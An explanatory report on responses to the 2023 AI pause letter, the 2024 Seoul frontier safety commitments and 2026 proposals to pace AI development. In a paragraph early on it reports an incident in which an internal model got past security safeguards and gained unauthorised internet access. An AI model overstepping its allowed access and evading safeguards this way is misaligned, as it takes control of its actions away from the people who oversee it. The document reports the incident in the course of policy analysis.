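# How Governments and AI Developers Received the 2023 Pause Letter and the Conditional Safety Commitments That Followed

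## The two kinds of request and how to compare their reception

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. No government ordered the pause, and the leading developers did not adopt it. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made conditional commitments that the British and South Korean governments had brokered. Each company promised to set limits on risk in advance, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits.

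By the autumn of 2026, developers themselves were making the requests. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had to slow down. Within days, President Trump and Congress were clearly in no rush to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). It is hard to judge how far each of these requests got, because they asked for different things and some of the people who welcomed them had helped to write them.

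### What a company would be stopping

A large language model, the kind of system at issue, consists of billions of numbers called weights, which its developers set in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, computers process a huge body of text and adjust the weights until the model predicts text well. Pretraining gives the model its basic abilities and is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Release is a separate decision. A company can let customers use the model over the internet while keeping the weights private, or it can publish the weights for anyone to run.

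A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, a level that changes as models improve. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text that the companies signed, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The pause letter instead used one model, GPT-4, as its threshold. Because nobody can test how powerful a model is before it exists, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) defines "more powerful" by the total computation used in training, but gives no figure.

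One reason to stop training, and not just release, is that a model can be stolen before it is released. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains that anyone with a model's weights, including a thief, can undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. In the primer's worked example, a company may not store a dangerous model until its security would keep terrorists from obtaining the weights. In practice, that probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

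A model can also cause trouble inside the company that made it. In September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused work after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. A rule about release would not have covered that model. Companies also use unreleased models to help build the next ones. Anthropic has announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable.

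Elon Musk, who leads the developer xAI, suggested a later stopping point. In response to Amodei's September essay, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Customers would then notice a slowdown while training runs continued.

In 2023 few companies had a relevant training run to stop, and the Future of Life Institute wrote of "a very small pool of actors" with the capability. Each company could halt only its own run, which is why the letter named governments as the fallback. From the first days, people disputed whether governments had the means to stop the runs. In Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed a pause, argued that only governments could stop every team. Arati Prabhakar, then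 director of the White House science office, was "not sure there is a single plug" to pull.

### A stop now, or a promise to stop later

An immediate pause is a stop that begins now and lasts for a stated time or until stated conditions hold, regardless of any one model's test results. The pause letter is a clear example. It asked for a pause of at least six months, which would not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. Suppose a government orders every company with a training run above a certain size to halt it for six months from 1 June. Firm A, three weeks into such a run, would have to halt even though its tests had found nothing dangerous.

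A conditional commitment is a promise made in advance to stop or add safeguards if a stated condition comes true. The Carnegie Endowment primer calls this an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if necessary. For example, a hypothetical Firm B might promise not to release any model that can coach a novice through making a nerve agent until outside testers have tried and failed to get that coaching out of it. Firm B then releases its spring model on schedule because it does badly on the chemistry tests, but holds back its autumn model because it does well on them.

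Most of the difficulty in a conditional commitment lies in defining the risk threshold, the level of capability or risk that triggers the promise, precisely enough to test. In Carnegie's example, a model crosses the threshold when it could give a malicious person without deep expertise, but with perhaps $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance (say, above 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can test this directly without making the weapon, so evaluators use easier substitutes, such as biology and chemistry questions, and argue that a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be near the threshold. Doing well is much weaker evidence that a model has crossed it, so a company can leave a margin and apply the safeguards when a model comes close.

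If a company has a training run under way, an immediate pause interrupts it on the first day, while a conditional commitment requires only some testing until a model reaches the threshold. People who think the threshold is far off can therefore sign without expecting to pause soon. Carnegie presents this as an advantage because people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on the commitment. But it also makes a long list of signatories weak evidence that they are willing to stop.

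"Pacing", the word developers took up in 2026, does not fit wholly into either kind. *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from the research group AI Futures Project, uses it to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, mix the two kinds. He wants the US government to have the power to halt a model that has become too powerful to contain easily, which is a threshold rule. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he also wants Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train successors for 60 to 90 days, a wait that does not appear to depend on any test result.

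### Crossing a threshold and waiting for rivals

People often confuse two conditions that a company might set for stopping. Under a threshold condition, the company stops if its model's risk reaches a stated level. Under a reciprocal condition, it stops only if its competitors stop too.

Firm B's promise has only a threshold condition. When its autumn model crosses the threshold, it holds the model back even if Firm C releases an equally dangerous one the next morning. Under a purely reciprocal condition, Firm C's chief executive might offer to halt training tomorrow if Firm D does, and Firm D's chief executive might make the same offer about Firm C. Neither firm has found anything alarming in its models. Both offers are sincere, but both firms keep training because each is waiting for the other to halt.

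One document can make a pause depend on both a threshold and a rival's conduct. The Carnegie Endowment discusses "escape clauses", under which a company that has promised to stop at a threshold may drop that promise if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building something more capable. The Seoul signatories included no such clause in their paragraph on stopping, although they reserved the right to change their approach later if they explained the change publicly.

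Reciprocal reasoning also shaped the pause debate. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of an industry-funded think tank, objected in Axios that a pause would let China gain an advantage. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may be right, but the same argument would not support a pause of several years.

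Amodei's position in late 2026 contains both kinds of reason, one about rivals and one about risk. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as saying that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, draws the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and an attempt at an international deal.

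The conditions also require different checks. An outsider needs test results to check a threshold, but for a reciprocal condition someone must verify whether the rival has stopped, which no company can arrange alone.

### Six steps of acceptance

A government or a company can accept a request to very different degrees.

| Step | What it means | Evidence that counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered | Someone who speaks for the government or company replies in public, for or against | A dated statement about this request |
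| Endorsed | They agree with the request and take on no duty | Words of agreement with the request itself, beyond general concern about AI |
| Signed | They put their name to a text | The text, and a reliable list of names |
| Published in detail | They issue their own document with thresholds and planned responses | The document, with its date and version |
| Acted on | They stop, delay or change something | What changed, when, for how long, and a reason that ties it to the request |
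| Enacted in law | A legislature or regulator makes the request binding | An official text in force, with someone empowered to enforce it |

Real cases do not always fit a single step. When Amodei published his September essay, Musk answered "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also agreed and promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither Musk nor Altman had fully endorsed the plan. The accounts are compatible because the executives endorsed the aim, and Altman also accepted one of Amodei's three proposals.

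The signatures also need checking, because the Future of Life Institute admitted that someone had added false names to the pause letter before it was ready to publish. The genuine signatories were individuals who did not commit their companies by signing, whereas the companies themselves signed the Seoul commitments.

A signature records a promise made on a given day, while halting a training run is a costly action, and either can happen without the other. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, but the leading developers went on training. Musk was among the first signatories, and his company xAI has since raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Anthropic, on the other hand, put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a decision that Amodei called proactive and unconnected to any security incident. The stop was partial, since UA.News notes that smaller-scale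 research continued, and so far the only evidence for it is the company's own word.

A company that agrees to pause immediately and never stops has broken its word, but the same isn't necessarily true of a company that made a conditional commitment. It may have kept its promise because no model crossed the threshold, or it may have tested badly or moved the threshold. The useful evidence is a record of what a company did when one of its models came close to the threshold.

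Law needs the strictest test, which is a public text in force. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described a Trump administration framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models, and noted in mid-October that the administration had not released it publicly. The framework may well change what companies do, which would count as evidence under "acted on", but it does not count as law without a public text.

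### Who wrote the request

The main difficulty in the comparison is authorship. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Governments received it from a campaign group and had no obligation to act on it.

*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments, reports that the UK and South Korea "have secured commitment from 16 global AI tech companies". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the agreement a world first. The South Korean minister, Lee Jong Ho, gave the companies more of the credit, describing them as having established the commitments in collaboration with the two governments. On either account, the ministers were praising something they had helped to produce,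 so their praise is better compared with the Future of Life Institute's opinion of its own pause letter than with the cool reception that letter received.

The same caution applies to the companies. OpenAI's Anna Makanju likened the Seoul commitments to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted the year before, so signing probably required OpenAI to do little that was new.

What governments did afterwards should count for more than what the hosts said on the day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers at Seoul agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, and anyone can check whether they did, although the British government that hosted the talks left office that same year, which complicates the test. For the companies, published frameworks and conduct are better evidence than the number of signatories. The 2026 calls offer a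 partial check on the comparison because developers wrote the request and governments once again received it from outside.

### The cases in order

- 22 March 2023: the date on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which the press covered from 29 March.
- Late 2023: the first AI companies publish conditional commitments of their own.
- 21 May 2024: 16 companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul.
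- 22 May 2024: ministers at the same summit agree to develop shared risk thresholds.
- 2024 and 2025: California's governor vetoes one frontier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and a year later signs another, SB 53.
- 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI join the Seoul signatories, as MLex (2025) reported.
- July 2026: an employees' letter asks for government support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.
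- 12 September 2026: Altman and Musk back Amodei's call to slow the frontier.
- September 2026: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of most of its capable models after a security incident.
- October 2026: the Trump administration has a framework for AI models that it has not made public.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, and OpenAI's leaders call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

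## How governments answered the 2023 pause letter

The pause letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the AI laboratories did not stop on their own, and to build much stronger AI regulation whether or not anyone paused. Most officials who commented in 2023 talked about regulation and said little about a moratorium. Two American senators made the bluntest statements on the pause itself in May, and both rejected it.

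### What the letter asked for and what it left open

The institute defined its GPT-4 threshold by the computation used in training, which OpenAI had not disclosed, so nobody outside the company knew exactly where the threshold was. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments published on 12 April, relied on an outside estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 700 percent more computation than the next closest model. If that was right, the pause would have mostly restricted OpenAI, which could not have trained anything larger than GPT-4, while its rivals could have trained models up to eight times larger than any they had built.

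The Future of Life Institute justified the letter's timing by quoting OpenAI. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute agreed and added, "That point is now." OpenAI's statement was close to a conditional commitment, but it didn't specify the condition, and the institute was trying to turn it into an immediate pause.

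Six months was a minimum, and the letter set no maximum and no test for when training could resume. In a Q&A published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months. By April it was saying the pause would last until labs had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could also take much longer. Its favourite precedent is also a poor fit for a fixed period. In the 1970s scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), and at the Asilomar conference of 1975 they and government experts prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for the rest. According to the institute, those rules let research go ahead safely. The other examples, in a footnote to the letter, include human cloning and eugenics, which are poor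 models for a six-month stop because societies that rejected them did not plan to start again.

The pause was also to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". The letter did not name the actors, or say who would verify the pause, how they would do it, or what would happen to a lab that cheated. This was a serious gap, because a training run uses thousands of specialised chips for months in data centres the company owns or rents, and outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are doing. The April brief partly filled this gap. It proposed that governments monitor the use of computing power in data centres, that sellers of chips and cloud services check who their customers were, and that software built into the chips alert regulators to large unauthorised runs. But almost none of this existed. The United States had required licences for exports of advanced chips since October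 2022, but only to certain destinations, so regulators could not use them to detect a run inside the United States, and companies in the restricted places had got round them by renting computing power from cloud providers. Building a monitoring system would probably have taken longer than the pause, so a pause that began in spring 2023 would have depended on trusting the labs to comply.

The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. It set no deadline and did not name the governments or the legal powers they would use. Surprisingly, a moratorium is not among the seven recommendations in the brief that the institute wrote for policymakers three weeks later. The closest is a rule that would make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a completed risk assessment, so a developer with a satisfactory assessment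 could go ahead. The institute offered the recommendations "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call", and it's hard to blame officials for discussing regulation when the campaign's own advice to them was about regulation.

During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote claims ample legal precedent for this standard and cites the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not pose an unreasonable safety risk. The OECD standard is looser, because a regulator can call a risk reasonable if the benefits outweigh it, while proof beyond a reasonable doubt leaves almost no room for risk. Since the letter claims that not even the creators of these systems can understand, predict or reliably control them, a strict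 reading of the protocol clause would have meant a pause of unknown length.

The letter also called on AI developers to work in parallel with policymakers on new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic, auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The April brief made several of these requests more specific. Independent auditors would have to certify powerful general-purpose systems before release, and developers of such systems would be strictly liable, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence. National agencies, on a model that the economist Anton Korinek had proposed at the Brookings Institution in 2021, would decide which systems needed oversight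 and could act on the risks they found.

### Washington's first answers

Arati Prabhakar was the first senior American official to respond. On the day the letter made the news, she told Axios she doubted there was a single plug to pull. She did not say a pause would be undesirable, but she did not offer to look for ways to bring one about. The White House press office forwarded a reporter's question to the National Security Council, which had still not commented more than 24 hours later, according to Fox News.

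On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News questioned the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the letter. According to the White House transcript, he summarised it as a warning from a thousand very smart people and asked, "They want you guys to regulate it. Will you?" Jean-Pierre replied that the letter raised challenges that the administration had already addressed in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022. She said a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a cohesive approach, with "prudence and safety foremost in mind", and that she had nothing to announce.

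Doocy had not asked about the six-month pause, and Jean-Pierre did not mention it. A pause came up only when Doocy quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter far too mild and had written that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die". The room laughed. Jean-Pierre said, "We have seen the letter. We understand what their concerns are", and returned to the comprehensive process. Reporters could reasonably take this as a no, but she never said whether the administration supported or opposed a pause. She claimed, in effect, that work on the regulatory requests had already begun.

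That claim was only partly true. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* lists the blueprint's five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. These principles deal with how companies design and use automated systems, not how powerful a model they may train. The blueprint was also voluntary guidance. AIP's *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* reports that on the day of the briefing Prabhakar announced a new federal resource centre for trustworthy AI at the Summit for Democracy, an international meeting Biden had convened. Such a centre could help companies that wanted to be careful.

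President Biden (2023), in *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, spoke about AI on 4 April without mentioning the letter. He said technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe "before making them public". Asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be." His standard applied to release, so a company could have trained a much more powerful system the next day and still met it. He asked Congress to legislate only on privacy, including limits on data collection and a ban on advertising directed at children. In June, Biden (2023), in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that he and Vice President Harris had called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May to stress their responsibility. Those contacts led to the companies' voluntary commitments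 in July.

Most members of Congress said nothing. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* noted that even Senator Gary Peters, who had led a hearing on AI earlier in March, had put out no statement. When reporters did find lawmakers willing to talk, the conversation was about regulation:

- Mike Rounds, a Republican leader of the Senate's AI caucus, wanted to hold AI to the ethics and privacy standards that already applied elsewhere.
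- Peters, a Democrat, planned a series of hearings in his committee.
- Michael Bennet, a Democrat, thought Congress could set up an agency in the long run, but that for now it was important for the industry "to police itself".
- Ken Buck, a Republican in the House, warned that Congress had wasted a decade on Big Tech and should not be caught asleep again.
- JD Vance, then a Republican senator, thought it "way too early" to say what Congress should do.

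In their comments to Fox News, none of the five backed a pause. The institute wanted companies to stop immediately and governments to step in if they didn't, whereas Bennet was content to leave the companies in charge in the short term and bring in the government later.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May

The most detailed exchange between legislators and people who had to defend or oppose a pause came seven weeks after the letter, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. *Oversight of A.I* (2023) is the committee's official record of the hearing, where the witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI who had signed the letter.

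Late in the session Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for six months without "any further AI development", and he asked each witness whether those leaders were right. Marcus corrected him, saying that some 27,000 people had signed by then and that the letter covered only "systems like GPT-5" and supported more research on trustworthy AI. But when Hawley pressed him on whether he endorsed the six-month pause, Marcus said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back deployment to something like 100 million people without outside review, but he was not sure anyone needed to pause the training of the next model. Altman and Montgomery both declined to support a pause. Hawley pressed Montgomery on whether a pause would help develop safety standards, and she said she wasn't sure how practical one was.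 That was the closest any senator came to arguing for the letter's main demand, and Hawley then moved on to his own preferred remedy, letting people sue.

Two senators then rejected the pause. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, warned that "the world won't wait" and that adversaries were moving ahead. He accepted safeguards but said he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign". Cory Booker, also a Democrat, said, "There will be no pause", because there was no enforcement body and nobody was pausing. Marcus agreed with him. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* reported that the consensus of the hearing was that AI would keep growing at the same pace.

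The two objections would need different answers. Blumenthal's is about rivals, and it would still hold if the United States could perfectly detect and stop training runs, unless China agreed to stop as well. Booker's is about enforcement. He was in effect saying that the letter's government backstop did not exist. That is a good reason to expect no pause in May 2023, but a weaker argument against wanting one, since the senators were in a position to write a bill creating the missing body.

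Several senators wanted such a body, though not to impose a pause. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power and proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licences. Altman and Marcus agreed, while Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators. Peter Welch, a Democrat, said he had concluded that "we absolutely have to have an agency". This came close to the letter's first regulatory request, and an agency could also stop a training run by withholding a licence. But the senators who took up the idea seem to have been thinking mainly about products and the harm they do to users, as with social media, and Altman had to tell Mazie Hirono that he saw licensing as more for future systems than for existing models.

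Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, asked how a law would define what it covered. The letter's answer was crude, since it simply used GPT-4 as the reference point. Altman said the easiest way was a threshold for the computation used in training, which lawmakers would have to adjust over time. He said he would prefer a list of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, which would be harder to write but more accurate. The hearing therefore discussed a risk threshold for licensing, but nobody proposed halting development at that threshold.

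Other senators also had doubts about the agency. Hawley expected the companies to capture it, as he thought companies usually did with agencies. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, said Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would outmaneuver them unless the agencies had enough money and scientific expertise. Hirono could not see how licensing would work for something so broad. Hawley's alternative, a federal right to sue, was still a version of the liability rules on the letter's list. On the scale set out earlier, by mid-May individual senators had endorsed some of the regulatory requests, and the pause had been "answered" with a refusal.

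### Answers outside the United States

The British government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, the day the letter reached the press. It planned to have existing regulators apply common principles instead of creating a new regulator. Officials must have written the paper before they could have read the letter, so it isn't a reply, but it shows that the government's position already differed from the institute's. By September the emphasis had changed. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told a conference in Washington that the AI summit Britain would host on 1 and 2 November was "aimed specifically at frontier AI". He hoped for a step towards an institutional framework for safety but, judging by Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, did not offer a halt in training.

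The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it was already well advanced when the pause letter appeared. The act would sort AI systems by the risk of their uses and place legal duties on makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In April 2023 members of the European Parliament working on the act issued their own open letter, in which they shared some of the pause letter's concern and called for an international summit on AI. They endorsed the alarm and faster regulation, but not the moratorium.

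UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, reacted within days. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its questions and answers that UNESCO had used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on its global principles for AI ethics. The institute had the most to gain from this account, but even so, the account describes a call to carry out principles that member states had adopted in 2021 and mentions no demand that anyone stop training.

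China did something a little like what the letter wanted, though it showed no sign of responding to it. By September it required approval for public products built on large models, such as chatbots. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that this was proof that governments can slow the release of AI if they want to. That seems right about release, and it counts against the view that governments are powerless. But the letter was concerned with training, and requiring approval for a product does not limit the training of the model underneath. Aguirre also acknowledged the surveillance implications of AI regulation by Beijing, and a democratic government could not simply copy the approach.

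### Did the letter move the agenda?

On 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that if anything competition had intensified. Defenders of the letter have since argued that it failed to bring about a pause but changed what governments talked about.

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published on 21 September, credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. It reports that the EU had since strengthened its draft law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, the White House had convened emergency meetings, and polls had shown public concern. The institute's demands had shifted to registration of large accumulations of computing power, audits, and licences for deploying powerful systems, with the burden on developers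 to prove safety. Aguirre still wanted governments to be able to halt development when it became dangerous, but said the steering wheel and the brakes "don't even exist right now". Axios judged that the organisers had lost the battle over the pause but "could be winning a longer-term fight", because the letter had made it normal to express deep fears about AI.

Some signatories were less impressed. Marcus wrote in the institute's own collection of statements that there had been a lot of talk and photo opportunities but not enough action, and that "No new laws have passed." This was true of the US Congress but too sweeping for the world as a whole, given China's approval process. Stuart Russell had compared governments' earlier attitude to an out-of-office reply to an email announcing the arrival of aliens; since the letter, he said, they had come back to the office and read the email. Jaan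 Tallinn, a Skype co-founder connected with the institute, said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded. If those were his aims, the letter achieved them, although it is easier to describe a campaign's purpose as raising awareness after its demand has failed.

A list of events after March 2023 cannot show that the letter caused them. Many of the measures that governments pointed to, or that the institute counted in its favour, predated the letter. Together, the April brief, the TechTarget article and the Senate record give a fairly good picture of what already existed.

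| Request in the letter | What existed or was under way before 22 March 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| New authorities for AI | Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence; a planned EU board under the AI Act; a 2022 House bill by Welch for a digital commission |
| Tracking of computing power | US licences for chip exports to certain destinations, from October 2022 |
| Auditing and certification | Assessments of high-risk systems in the draft AI Act; a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk, from January 2023 |
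| Liability | A proposed EU directive on liability |
| Public funding for safety research | A US plan for a national AI research resource, meant to widen access to data and tools and not specific to safety |

New York, Maryland and Illinois had also passed laws on automated hiring tools. Chris Meserole, who directed AI work at the Brookings Institution, argued in TechTarget that the letter wrongly assumed a need for a fundamentally new system, and that the world instead needed "to upgrade the legislative and regulatory efforts already underway". He had a point about most of the regulatory list. The blueprint Jean-Pierre cited on 30 March was already five months old, and the AI Act would have gone through the European Parliament in 2023 with or without the letter.

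Meserole's argument is much weaker for the most powerful models. The older measures dealt with particular uses, exports, or voluntary good practice, and none of those in the table gave a government the power to stop a dangerous training run. In the six months after March, officials began to discuss frontier models as a separate subject. The Senate discussed an agency to license them, and Britain planned a summit on them. If the letter affected the agenda, it most likely did so here.

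There is some direct evidence of that effect. A White House press secretary had to address the subject the day after the news broke. Marcus, who had signed the letter, testified in May, and Blumenthal entered a memorandum from the institute into the hearing record. In July the same subcommittee heard Yoshua Bengio and Russell, two of the letter's leading signatories (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Amodei testified beside them. The Senate might have invited Bengio and Russell anyway because of their eminence, but the letter had made them public advocates on this question.

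The letter's influence is hard to separate from other causes that were pushing in the same direction at the same time. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and GPT-4 only days before the letter. Hawley opened the May hearing by saying that it could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness", and he did not credit the letter. OpenAI was itself asking for licences. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group whose founder signed the pause letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission in the same week to stop new GPT releases. The letter and the chatbots explain the rising public worry in polls about equally well.

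Some critics thought the letter had done harm. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued in TechTarget that it would shift policymakers' attention from making AI safe "to simply how to make them stop". The record of 2023 does not support this, since officials hardly discussed stopping AI and spent their time on safety rules. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they needed. Hoffman had a commercial interest, but the loss of goodwill he describes is plausible.

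The letter probably brought forward a debate that ChatGPT had made inevitable, and focused it more on the most powerful models. It may have gained the campaigners a few months and some invitations to testify. By September, Aguirre saw the British summit as the best bet for slowing AI down. He told Axios that it was "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role there, and that American legislation might pass in 2024. He thought the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House were "not nearly up to the task".

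## How AI developers answered the 2023 pause letter

None of the leading developers agreed to pause. Most did not refuse outright either, and their leaders said very little publicly about the letter between March and September 2023.

### What the companies said

On 29 March, the day the letter made the news, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded two days later on the Hard Fork podcast. He thought the spirit of the letter was good and that the people behind it had meant to start a conversation. He also agreed that governments should regulate AI, but he would not commit to a pause. When asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to pause, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?", according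 to Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*. He saw no effective way to pause without governments.

Pichai never said that Google would stop if the others did, though his remark sounds like a reciprocal condition, and Google carried on. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reported in September that the company would release Gemini, its next-generation model, that autumn. A model so close to release had very probably been in training for at least part of the six months, so Google is the most likely of the companies to have done what the letter asked them not to do. The Future of Life Institute counted the leaders of DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, among those who had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation, but that doesn't show whether they wanted a pause.

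Anthropic was even more guarded. A spokesperson told Fortune it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to AI safety and pointed the magazine to an older blog post. Anthropic did not say under what conditions it would pause until September, when it published its own policy.

Microsoft declined to comment. Its co-founder Bill Gates, who no longer ran the company, called a pause impractical, but he was speaking for himself. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also spoke for himself when he wrote on Twitter that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise. Meta was behind OpenAI and Google, so a limit set at GPT-4 would have constrained it less. The organisers objected more to Meta's practice of publishing model weights, and a pause in training would not have restricted weights that anyone could already download. In September Max Tegmark, the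 MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called for strict control of open models and compared sharing them to handing out blueprints for biological weapons.

OpenAI's Sam Altman gave no substantive response for about two weeks. Speaking by video to an event at MIT on 13 April, he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He agreed with parts of its thrust and said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety before releasing it. That work delayed the release of a model that already existed, whereas the letter's signatories wanted companies to pause training and agree on safety rules before building the next one.

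### Was OpenAI pausing anyway?

Altman also objected that an early version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he told the MIT audience, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. If he was right, OpenAI, the company the letter would have constrained most, was already doing the main thing the letter asked for.

What is publicly known of OpenAI's schedule comes almost entirely from Altman:

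- GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023, and he said OpenAI had finished training it well over six months earlier, so training ended by about mid-September 2022.
- In April 2023, according to AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023), he said the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways.
- On 16 May he told the Senate subcommittee under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, which takes the schedule to mid-November.
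- In June he was still saying that GPT-5 was "nowhere close", the phrase in the headline of The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.
- OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

The six-month pause the letter called for would have ended on 22 September 2023. By Altman's account, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 during that period. His testimony is the best evidence for this, because lying to Congress is a crime and he volunteered a fact he could have kept vague.

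OpenAI could hold off on GPT-5 and still train a model more powerful than GPT-4, because GPT-5 is a product name and OpenAI decides which model gets it. Altman said in April that the company was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues. By September it was planning visual upgrades to GPT-4 and had introduced DALL-E 3, an image generator. The letter allowed companies to refine existing systems, so most of this work was probably within its terms. But nobody outside OpenAI could check, because the company had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4.

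OpenAI clearly did not meet the letter's remaining terms. The pause had to be verifiable and include all the key actors, and OpenAI's met neither condition. The laboratories were also supposed to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with outside experts, but Altman did not describe OpenAI's gap in training as time for that work.

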